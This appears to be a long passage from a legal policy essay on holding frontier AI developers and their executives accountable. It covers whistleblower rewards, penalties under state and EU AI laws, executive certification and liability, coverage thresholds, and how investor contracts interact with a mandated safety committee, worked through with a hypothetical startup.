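The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2011. It also bars companies from obstructing reports to it, and in 2023 it fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to a reward.

Rewarding whistleblowers seems to bring in more reports. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of large American fraud cases in health care, where the law often lets them share in what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

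The SEC's formula would work badly with state AI laws because their penalties are small. In the example, California could fine the company at most $2 million for two violations, failing to follow its framework and lying about it. The tester would get between $200,000 and $600,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. The formula also pays only after a sanction, but the most valuable tip would come before the release, when there might be nothing to fine.

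A better scheme would pay fixed awards from a fund financed by developers, including for information that stopped a dangerous release. The usual objection is that employees will go to the government before the company has a chance to fix the problem. The SEC addresses this by treating an employee who reports internally first as having reported to the SEC on the same day, as long as she goes to the SEC within 120 days. A developer's staff could have the same right, with a shorter period for urgent dangers.

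### Who can sue

Stockholders could bring a derivative suit against the chief executive for breaking the law and costing the company money, though they would face the same hurdles as in the oversight cases. The parents of a child killed by the pathogen could not bring this suit, because the claim belongs to the company. Delaware also requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the wrong occurred, so the parents could not buy a share afterwards and sue.

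A narrow exception applies if the company runs out of money. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent corporation can bring derivative claims. Victims who had won a judgment against the developer would be creditors. In bankruptcy, however, a trustee normally takes over such claims, and the victims would share any money recovered with the banks and suppliers.

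Only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties under California's SB 53 and under Illinois's law. New York's law rules out private suits, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. These limits prevent many weak lawsuits over badly worded documents. They also mean that nothing happens if the attorney general lacks staff who understand AI or doesn't want to anger a large employer. The Midas Project, for example, could accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53 but could not take the claim to court.

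The Clean Water Act lets citizens affected by pollution sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. Any penalty goes to the Treasury. An AI statute could give similar rights to whistleblowers or state-approved organisations. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, so such suits would fit better in state courts.

A public benefit corporation that abandons its purpose is harder to deal with. Delaware's attorney general cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, but can ask the Court of Chancery under section 284 of the Delaware Code to revoke any corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The attorney general could argue that a company that ignores its stated benefit is misusing the corporate form, but a court would probably hesitate to wind up a company worth hundreds of billions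 of dollars on that ground.

Nevada is similar. Its benefit corporation law leaves enforcement mainly to the company, its stockholders and its directors, while the state has a general power to take legal action against corporations that misuse their privileges. Neither state's power would help against a company that lawfully drops its benefit corporation status, as xAI did. A governance statute should therefore let the attorney general seek smaller remedies, such as an order to hold a proper vote or to restore a safety committee. Two attorneys general can already enforce terms of this kind under OpenAI's agreements.

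### What the company would pay

The table sets the maximum penalties against a developer whose revenue is running at $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute.

| Measure | Maximum penalty on the company | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, enacted | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, enacted, effective January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 24 |
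| Illinois SB 315, enacted | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 24 |
| EU AI Act, in force for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days ($1.95 billion) |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order; $1 million for other violations | 81 minutes for each day; 8 minutes |
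| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | $1 million a day | 8 minutes for each day |

New York and Illinois also charge developers $1,000 a day, or half a second of revenue, for failing to file a statement naming their owners, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* and the Illinois Act. The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) and, for ordinary violations, from PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a third-party summary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) gives the figure for the discussion draft. Another Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit models for government testing before release and impose daily fines on those that refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier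 AI*.

The state penalties used to be larger. California's bill once allowed $10 million per violation. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", as Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports.

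On the figures used earlier, the company gains $250 million by releasing the model without the fix. California's $2 million fine would take away less than 1% of that gain, even if the company were certain to be caught. If the company had a one in four chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain. Of the fines in the table, only the European one could reach that amount for a single violation.

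Even the European fine may be smaller than the run rate suggests. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the EU calculates the fine from turnover in the previous financial year. If the company's turnover that year was $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. With a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $150 million, and the release would be profitable again. A statute for fast-growing companies should base the fine on revenue from the last four quarters if that figure is higher.

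Daily penalties, by contrast, put pressure on a company to stop a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that ignored a provisional emergency order for 45 days could owe $450 million for one violation. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty would apply to the release in the example only if the secretary had already issued an order.

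Small fines still have some effect, because the duty of loyalty forbids directors to treat them as a cost of doing business, and customers such as hospitals may avoid a supplier that has broken a safety law. Very large fines give managers more reason to hide a violation. Legislators could allow fines of several percent of revenue for deliberate breaches and concealment, and keep smaller fines for late or incomplete documents.

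### Making executives sign

Stockholders ultimately pay a company's fine, and the person who chose to break the rule may have left by then. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious faults. Section 906 requires a second certification and makes it a crime to sign a false one. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine if the signer knew it was false, and 20 years and $5 million if the signer also acted wilfully.

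It is difficult to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge, after the company overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy argued that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Certification probably does more good before anything goes wrong than after. Executives who have to sign usually make their subordinates sign too, so the executives are more likely to hear about a problem. New York's cybersecurity regulation, for example, requires a firm's top executive and its head of information security to certify every year that the firm materially complied with the rules, or to admit that it did not.

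In the pathogen example, the law could require the chief executive and the head of testing to certify before each release that the required tests were complete, that the board had received the testers' unedited report, and that the certificate listed every exception to the framework. Both would know whether those statements were true. Certifying that the model was "safe" would be much less useful, because executives could not know whether it was, and one who lied could claim to have believed it.

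### Liability without knowledge

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, an executive commits a misdemeanor if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he knew about the violation. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses and wrote to him. He left the matter to his staff, and he was fined $250 after a later inspection found rodents again.

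The penalties can include prison. In 2010 salmonella from an Iowa egg producer, Quality Egg, made thousands of people ill. Its owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty under the doctrine without admitting that they had known about the contamination. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

Applied to AI, the doctrine would stop the chief executive from claiming that nobody had told him about the failed pathogen test. But punishing him for a danger that no test could have revealed would be unfair. A statute could avoid this by limiting the doctrine to specific failures he had the power to correct, such as releasing a model without the required test. The FRONTIER Act is much narrower, with criminal penalties only for wilful violations of emergency orders. According to PolicyRisk, the maximum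 is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after few individuals were penalised over the financial crisis. Regulators must approve anyone who takes a senior role, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which makes it hard to claim that a matter was someone else's job. When a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager if they prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

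Regulators have punished few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's report. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready to run the bank's new computer system. When TSB moved its customers' data to that system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. Abarca's case is a close parallel for AI because he was a technical executive who relied on assurances he should have checked.

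The regime may influence managers even if they never face an enforcement case. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said it had improved individual behaviour, although the reviewer was also their supervisor. The statement of responsibilities would be the most useful part for an AI developer. It costs little and could name who decides on releases, who protects model weights and who can shut down an agent. The rest of the regime requires a regulator with the skill to judge whether managers took reasonable steps.

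### Taking back pay and banning executives

A founder with $10 billion of stock would hardly notice a $1 million fine, so the law could reclaim pay instead. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires chief executives and chief financial officers to return a year's bonuses and profits from selling company stock if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Courts have applied this even when someone else committed the misconduct. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover excess bonuses from executives after correcting their accounts, whether or not anyone was at fault.

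Both rules apply only when there are errors in the accounts, so neither would cover a false safety report. An AI statute could make a false safety report a trigger and include stock awards. It would still have little effect on founders, most of whose wealth comes from shares they received when they started the company.

Disqualification affects executives regardless of their wealth. American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as directors or officers of listed companies, and British courts can disqualify unfit directors for two to 15 years. A ban on holding any senior post at a frontier developer would be a serious threat to someone who cares more about building AI than about money. The ban should also cover advisory roles and controlling stakes, or a banned founder could keep running the company from outside.

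### Who ends up paying

Companies can promise to indemnify their directors and officers, which means repaying their costs from a lawsuit, and can buy insurance for costs the company cannot repay. In Delaware, indemnification generally requires that the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. Insurance can cover damages that a director owes to the company itself, which the company cannot repay.

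| Sanction | What the company or an insurer can cover |
|---|---|
| Damages in a derivative suit | Insurance can pay settlements and many judgments, though policies usually exclude proven fraud |
| Conviction for a false certificate | The company can advance legal costs, but not serve the sentence; a knowing lie usually rules out repaying the fine |
| Conviction as a responsible officer | The company may repay a fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct unlawful |
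| British regulator's fine on a senior manager | Nobody may insure the fine, but insurance can cover legal costs |
| Recovery of bonuses by a listed company | The company may not repay the executive, but could raise his future pay |
| Disqualification | Nothing removes the ban, though a company could soften it with a large severance payment |

Insurance matters most for outside directors. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) searched 25 years of American cases and found only 13 in which outside directors of listed companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

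A legislature could let insurance cover legal costs and honest mistakes but require executives to pay a share of any penalty themselves, such as a year's total pay. This would be more sensible than banning all insurance for safety breaches, because a careful director without insurance might lose their house over a case that a good lawyer would have won. Insurers could also encourage better controls by charging more to companies with weak ones, although they have few past AI accidents on which to base their prices.

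### Whether liability drives away good directors

Some evidence supports the fear that liability deters candidates. Naaraayanan and Nielsen's *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (2021) studied a change in Indian law that increased directors' exposure to liability. People became less willing to serve at companies with high legal and regulatory risk, especially where the business was hard to monitor. Frontier developers also face high legal and regulatory risk and are hard to monitor.

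Sarbanes-Oxley had milder effects in the United States. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that the cost of directors' insurance doubled and directors' pay rose, but boards became larger and more independent. Developers could afford these higher costs. But few academics have the savings to risk a large judgment for serving as a director, so legislators would do better to aim the harshest penalties at executives, who run the company and earn the most from a release. Outside directors could face a capped penalty for skipping a required step.

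### Whether liability discourages written warnings

If a tester's email might send her manager to prison, she may phone him instead, and he may prefer that. Something similar already happens after cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a report, in case it helps plaintiffs. The company then has no written account of how to prevent the next attack.

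The SolarWinds case increased these worries. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, quoting internal messages and presentations in which staff described security weaknesses. Security executives at other companies warned that people would stop writing down such weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The longest-surviving claim concerned a public statement that the company's security was good, so the case against Brown rested partly on what the company had told its customers.

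A safe harbour can reverse the incentive by making the record protect the person who keeps it. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for a pilot's accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. This gives pilots a reason to describe their mistakes in writing. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. SB 53 has a weaker safe harbour, which excuses a developer's false statements about catastrophic risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

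An AI statute could protect managers from personal liability if they put a warning in writing, sent it to the board safety committee within two days and recorded what they did about it. Managers without such a record would have to prove their diligence some other way. The protection should cover only individuals, so that victims could still sue the company, and it should exclude anyone who lied or ignored a clear warning. Otherwise lawyers would produce a standard memo for every release, and managers could avoid responsibility by signing it.

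In the pathogen example, a head of testing who forwarded the tester's report to the committee that afternoon would not be personally liable, even if the directors then did nothing. The chief executive would be liable because he knew about the result and let the company publish a false report.

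## Setting size thresholds and fitting the law to venture-backed companies

A governance statute needs a test for which companies it covers, because a startup with three founders and $10 million could not pay for a safety committee, an internal audit team and an outside auditor, and a model it trained for $1 million would be unlikely to endanger anyone. The statute also has to account for contracts that a company signed years earlier as a startup, which may give an investor the board seat or veto that the statute would give to someone else.

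### The tests in current laws and proposals

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same test. A computing threshold defines frontier developers, and a revenue threshold defines the large ones, which have much heavier duties. DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same computing threshold, which is ten times the European Union's.

| Measure | Who has some duties | Who has the heaviest duties |
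|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, enacted | Anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same developers, if revenue with affiliates was above $500 million last year |
| New York RAISE Act, enacted, effective January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted, effective January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
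| EU AI Act, in force | Companies that put general-purpose models on the European market | Those whose model took more than 10^25 operations, or whose model the European Commission designates |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced | Developers above a computing threshold | Larger developers, in tiers |
| Anthropic's framework, proposed | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | The same developers |

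The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers in each tier must also follow the rules for the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The figures for Anthropic's framework come from Baker Botts. ARI proposes another combined threshold of 10^26 operations and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year.

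Renting enough chips to perform 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours. Reaching the European threshold would cost about $14 million. Newer chips are cheaper for the same work, and neither estimate includes salaries or failed experiments.

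### What a computing test misses

A computing test is useful because a company can apply it before training begins, but some developers need much less computing than others to build a comparable model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses at one time) for each fragment of text the model reads. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion fragments, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in total. It competed with the leading American models of its day at about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

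A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. JD Supra notes that New York's original law expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, while California's does not. New York dropped the provision when it adopted California's definitions.

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, creates another gap. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends 10^22 more on removing its refusal to answer questions about pathogens. California adds the two figures to decide whether the result is a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the startup probably has no duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*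 (2026), New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other people's models.

The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The startup used 0.005%. A better rule for this case would depend on what the startup did. For instance, it could cover anyone who publishes a frontier model after removing its safeguards.

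None of the three state laws exempts developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These developers have the same duties as any other on the day of release, but afterwards they cannot monitor most users or withdraw the model. They may also earn little from a model they give away, and would then avoid the heavier duties.

### What revenue and spending tests miss

Revenue is a sensible basis for expensive duties because it measures what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At its launch it said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If it passed 10^26 operations and kept to that plan, it would be a frontier developer, but it would not have the revenue to count as a large one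 until the danger was greatest.

The first version of New York's law would have covered such a company. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it applied to developers that had spent over $5 million on computing for a single model and over $100 million in total, before legislators replaced this spending test with the revenue test.

A revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A company that had revenue of $400 million in 2028 and $5 billion in 2029 would not count as large until January 2030. The result can also depend on accounting rules. If customers pay a cloud store $600 million for a developer's models and the store keeps 20%, the developer might record revenue of $600 million or $480 million, depending on whether the rules treat the developer or the store as the seller.

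Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent from avoiding the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But the state laws define an affiliate by control without defining control. A venture fund that owned 60% of a laboratory and 60% of a software company with $600 million in revenue would probably control both, so the laboratory would count as large even if it had no customers. A cloud supplier with 30% of the laboratory's shares might not be an affiliate, even if the laboratory could not train models without it.

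A spending test covers a well-funded laboratory with no sales, but a company can avoid the test by relabeling research as product development, much as it could relabel work to meet a quota for safety research. A supplier may also invest in a laboratory by giving it computing credits, which might not appear as cash spending, so the statute should count credits at their market price.

The best test would probably combine a computing threshold with a revenue or spending threshold, as Anthropic's framework does, but with a spending figure closer to ARI's $100 million. This test would still miss efficient developers, so a regulator should have the power, as the European Commission does, to designate dangerous models that took little computing power to train.

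Any fixed size threshold will become outdated. According to California Assembly analysts, legislators removed the attorney general's power to change SB 53's coverage by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a company could know before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this. That protects investors from surprises, but the legislature must pass another law to change the coverage.

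### Investors' seats and vetoes

A company that meets one of these tests may need its investors' permission to comply. Investors who buy preferred stock usually want influence over budgets, senior appointments and any sale of the company.

The National Venture Capital Association's model documents typically let preferred stockholders block changes to the charter or the size of the board. The company may also need approval from the directors chosen by investors to spend outside the budget, hire or fire executives, or license important technology. A voting agreement requires the main stockholders to vote for one another's board candidates.

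A safety committee could conflict with all of these rights. If contracts already assign all five seats on a board, the company can add independent directors only if investors agree to a larger board. An investor's director may be able to refuse the committee an unbudgeted $2 million to repeat a pathogen test. The same director might also have to approve dismissing a chief executive who hid the results.

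Delaware has recently made it easier for stockholders to get vetoes by contract. The day before the investment bank Moelis & Company listed its shares in 2014, it signed an agreement that required it to get the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision, including the annual budget. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the vetoes invalid because only the charter could take away so much of the board's authority. Venture investors often have similar vetoes in contracts as well as in charters, so the ruling alarmed their lawyers.

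The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the state's corporation law. It lets a company promise its stockholders that it will not take specified actions without their consent, even if its charter does not provide for such a promise. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision in January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late, and did not decide whether the vetoes were valid.

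Under Section 122(18), a term in a stockholder contract is unenforceable if it would violate Delaware law when written into the company's charter. If Delaware's corporation law gave safety committees the power to delay releases and said that no charter could remove it, a conflicting stockholder contract would be unenforceable. But this limit covers only Delaware law, so a statute from California or Congress would itself have to override the contract.

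Without such an override, a company might owe an investor damages for delaying a release on safety grounds. Suppose it has promised the investor not to postpone a planned release by more than 30 days without consent, and its safety committee imposes a 90-day delay. Contract law often excuses people from doing what a statute forbids. Here the statute would only permit the committee to delay, so the investor could argue that the company chose to break its promise.

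Founders' special shares cause more trouble with votes than with contracts. A founder who owns 30% of the stock through shares with ten votes each has 81% of the votes if everyone else has one vote a share. He can block any charter amendment that stockholders must approve. A statute could count each share once when stockholders elect safety directors, which would cut his vote to 30%. But that would give more power to ordinary investors, who may care less about safety than he does. Reserving a few board seats for people with no stake in the company would be more reliable.

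### Investors that are also suppliers or rivals

Large cloud companies invest in AI developers, sell them computing power and compete with them. A director from such a company could read a safety report and learn when a rival model will launch and which safeguard is failing. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while antitrust authorities were examining the relationship.

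Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, forbids anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations if each has capital and retained profits above a threshold of about $54 million in 2026. Enforcers argue that it also applies when a company sends a different representative to each board. It is unsettled whether the law covers observers, who attend board meetings but do not vote.

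Section 8 has exceptions that could cover large AI companies. It does not apply if either company's competing sales are below about $5.4 million or below 2% of its total sales. An executive of a rival could therefore join the board of a laboratory that had raised $2 billion but sold nothing. A company with $400 billion in revenue could also be exempt while selling $7 billion of competing AI services, because that is less than 2% of its sales.

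Section 8 also makes it harder for companies to share the few people qualified to oversee AI safety, because one expert could not normally sit on both OpenAI's board and Anthropic's. Legislators should not relax that rule, because a shared director might pass on secrets or help the companies coordinate their releases. An AI statute could close the gaps for investors that are also rivals by barring their employees from seeing unreleased test results and from sitting on the safety committee, regardless of the size of their competing sales.

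### Deals that move the team

A covered company can also be absorbed by another one. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August.

Suppose an investment fund that has never trained a model above the threshold hires 180 of a laboratory's 200 researchers and licenses the laboratory's model weights. The laboratory keeps its legal duties but has lost the people who could run its pathogen tests. The fund now has those people and the model, but it is not a frontier developer under the state laws until it starts a training run above the threshold. In California, the researchers would also lose SB 53's whistleblower protection when they changed employers.

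Investors may favour such a deal over waiting for a safety fix. If they put in $2 billion with the right to be repaid first, and a buyer offers $2.1 billion for the company, they receive $2 billion and the other stockholders share $100 million. A delay that scared off the buyer could cost the investors nearly all of their $2 billion, but the other stockholders would lose at most $100 million. Many investors also have drag-along rights, which let them force other stockholders to accept a sale. In 2023 the Court of Chancery allowed stockholders to agree in advance not to sue over such a sale, except where directors deliberately harmed them.

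A statute could treat a firm as the developer's successor if, within a year, it obtained rights to the developer's model and hired more than half of its research staff. The developer's existing safety framework and any delay on a release would then bind that firm. Britain's competition authority took a similar approach in 2024, when it decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal. The statute should also provide that a promise not to sue over a sale does not waive safety duties.

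### One company from its first money to its listing

Suppose three researchers start a company called Marlow in San Francisco in 2027 and incorporate it in Delaware. The table follows the company under present state laws and a hypothetical statute that requires large developers to have a safety committee of three disinterested directors. The costs are guesses, meant only to show their size relative to Marlow's cash.

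| Stage | Duties that begin | Who must agree to new contracts | Yearly compliance cost and share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round, 2027; $10 million in cash | None under the frontier laws | Founders and seed investor, if they plan ahead | $20,000, or 0.2% |
| Large round and large run, 2028; $2 billion in cash, no revenue | Incident reports, a basic report on each released model, whistleblower protection | Nobody, unless existing staff contracts restrict reports | $2 million, or 0.1% |
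| Large developer, January 2030; $1 billion in cash, $700 million in revenue last year | Safety framework, risk reports, disclosure of owners, Illinois audit, safety committee | Board, founders and both main investors | $15 million, or 1.5% |
| Listing, 2031; $5 billion in cash | Independent audit committee and regular reports to investors | Board and stockholders, for a new charter | $25 million, or 0.5% |

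At the seed stage Marlow sells 20% of its shares for $10 million, and its board has two founders and an investor. Paying three safety experts $150,000 each would use 4.5% of that money every year, so a law like Fan and Nguyen's, with no size threshold, would be a real burden. At almost no cost, the investor could promise now, in one paragraph, to approve any later change to the board or charter that a safety law required.

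In March 2028 a venture fund and a cloud supplier each invest $1 billion in Marlow. The company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $280 million at the earlier prices. It becomes a frontier developer on the day the run starts. Its research budget is $800 million a year. Marlow would meet ARI's test and New York's original test, but not the one in Anthropic's framework.

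Marlow's duties at this stage are light. If it releases the model, it must publish the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. It does not have to publish a safety framework or the result of a pathogen test. If it uses the model only internally, it does not have to publish a report or send the state a summary of the risks.

The state penalties are even lighter. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. California might still be able to use its general law against unfair business practices, and an employee who suffered retaliation could sue. Europe is much stricter. If Marlow offered the model there, it would have to meet all the duties for the most capable models, because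 the training run is 20 times the European threshold.

Marlow's board now has two founders, one director from each new investor and one independent director. In 2029 Marlow launches a product and earns $700 million. It becomes a large developer on January 1, 2030, and needs a published framework immediately, since California and New York allow no grace period. It must also file ownership statements before it can lawfully operate its model in New York or Illinois. The statements must name the fund, the supplier and anyone else with a 5% stake. Illinois gives newly large developers 90 days before they must hire an auditor, so that requirement applies to Marlow from April 1.

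The hypothetical safety committee needs three disinterested directors, and Marlow has one. Adding two seats requires consent from holders of a majority of the newest class of preferred stock. The fund and the supplier each own half of that class, so either can refuse or ask for something in return, such as a lower share price in the next funding round. The founders and both investors must also amend the voting agreement. If the supplier refuses, Marlow has to break either its contract or the law. Because $15 million is a small sum for a company with $1 billion, the obstacle is the supplier's consent.

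Listing removes most of these obstacles. Preferred stock normally converts into ordinary shares, and the investors' contractual vetoes and board seats usually end. The company also has to adopt a new charter, so this is the easiest time to add permanent protections for the safety committee. But the founders may also use the listing to give themselves ten votes a share, or to sign an agreement like the one at Moelis. A statute that regulated the board only after listing would also not have covered Marlow's first three years of training frontier models.

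### Phasing, grace periods and exemptions

Phased duties would let Marlow take on more of the law's requirements as it grew. When it started its first large training run in 2028, it could name one person responsible for safety, test the model before staff used it and give the directors the results. The same penalties should apply from the start, scaled to what the company can pay. The committee and internal audit could follow once it spent $100 million a year on training, and outside audits once it reached $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

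Anthropic's investors accepted something similar by contract. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages as the company passed deadlines and fundraising milestones. Investors knew about the stages before they bought their shares. A legislature can give later investors the same warning by setting the stages early and rarely changing them.

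Adding obligations in several small steps is also better than adding them all at one threshold, because companies avoid crossing thresholds that sharply increase their obligations. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman's *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) found that some companies near the $75 million threshold for Section 404 stayed below it by investing less and paying more cash to stockholders. An AI developer could similarly stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations by planning a training run of 9.9 × 10^25.

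Grace periods give companies time to comply. Stock exchanges let a newly listed company start with one independent member on its audit committee, as long as it has an independent majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. If two companies start to compete after a director has joined both boards, the Clayton Act normally gives him a year to leave one. A year would be reasonable for recruiting safety directors but too long to wait before testing models, because Marlow could release several in that time.

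Phasing and a grace period would not help if the supplier kept refusing. The statute should therefore make a contract term unenforceable to the extent that it prevents compliance, penalises a delay that the safety committee orders, or requires an investor's consent for compliance or such a delay. It should leave other investor rights alone. The supplier could then no longer block the two safety directors, but it would keep its own seat and its vote on a sale.

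Investors might argue that a state override violates the Constitution's ban on state laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018) the Supreme Court asked whether a law substantially impairs a contract and, if it does, whether it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. A narrow override would have a good chance of passing that test. The ban does not apply to Congress, or to contracts that people sign after the law passes.

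The JOBS Act of 2012 instead exempted young companies from some rules. As enacted, it let companies with less than $1 billion in revenue go public and then follow lighter rules for up to five years, without Section 404's outside audit. In *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (2015), Dambra, Field and Gustafson estimated that the Act led to 21 more listings a year. In *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (2017), Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon found no reduction in the direct costs of listing, and found that companies using the exemptions sold their shares at larger discounts.

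The exemption is a poor model for safety duties. A small listed company with bad accounts mostly puts at risk the people who chose to buy its shares, and they can demand a lower price for taking that risk. Marlow's model could endanger people who had never heard of the company, even while the company had no revenue. It makes sense to exempt Marlow from some paperwork, such as the ownership statement or a second audit for another state, but not from pathogen tests.

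### Whether the costs protect incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often argue that fixed costs favour companies that are already large. Marlow's $15 million would be about 2% of its revenue in 2029, but only 0.02% for a developer earning $65 billion. Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, and a sceptic might infer that they expected it to burden competitors more than themselves. Whatever their motive, the law would also cost them less than it cost others because they had already published safety frameworks.

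European privacy law gives the argument some support. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and that the market among those suppliers became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. But the regulation applied to companies of almost any size, whereas a law that starts at $500 million in revenue would not affect a competitor until that competitor was a substantial business.

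The usual reply is that the present thresholds cover only a handful of companies, which seems right for the heaviest American duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly qualify. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train models and have far more than $500 million in revenue, so each would qualify with a single training run above 10^26 operations. The total is therefore five to eight companies, within Ball and Ramakrishnan's range of five to ten. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba could raise it if they passed the computing threshold and the state laws applied to them.

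The reply is weaker if the threshold is lower or computing prices fall. Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025. If computing prices halved every two and a half years, the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from $140 million to $35 million in five years, and many more startups could afford one. They would still not count as large developers without the revenue, but a statute with a test based on computing power alone would soon apply to them in full. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal uses such a test, according to Biometric Update.

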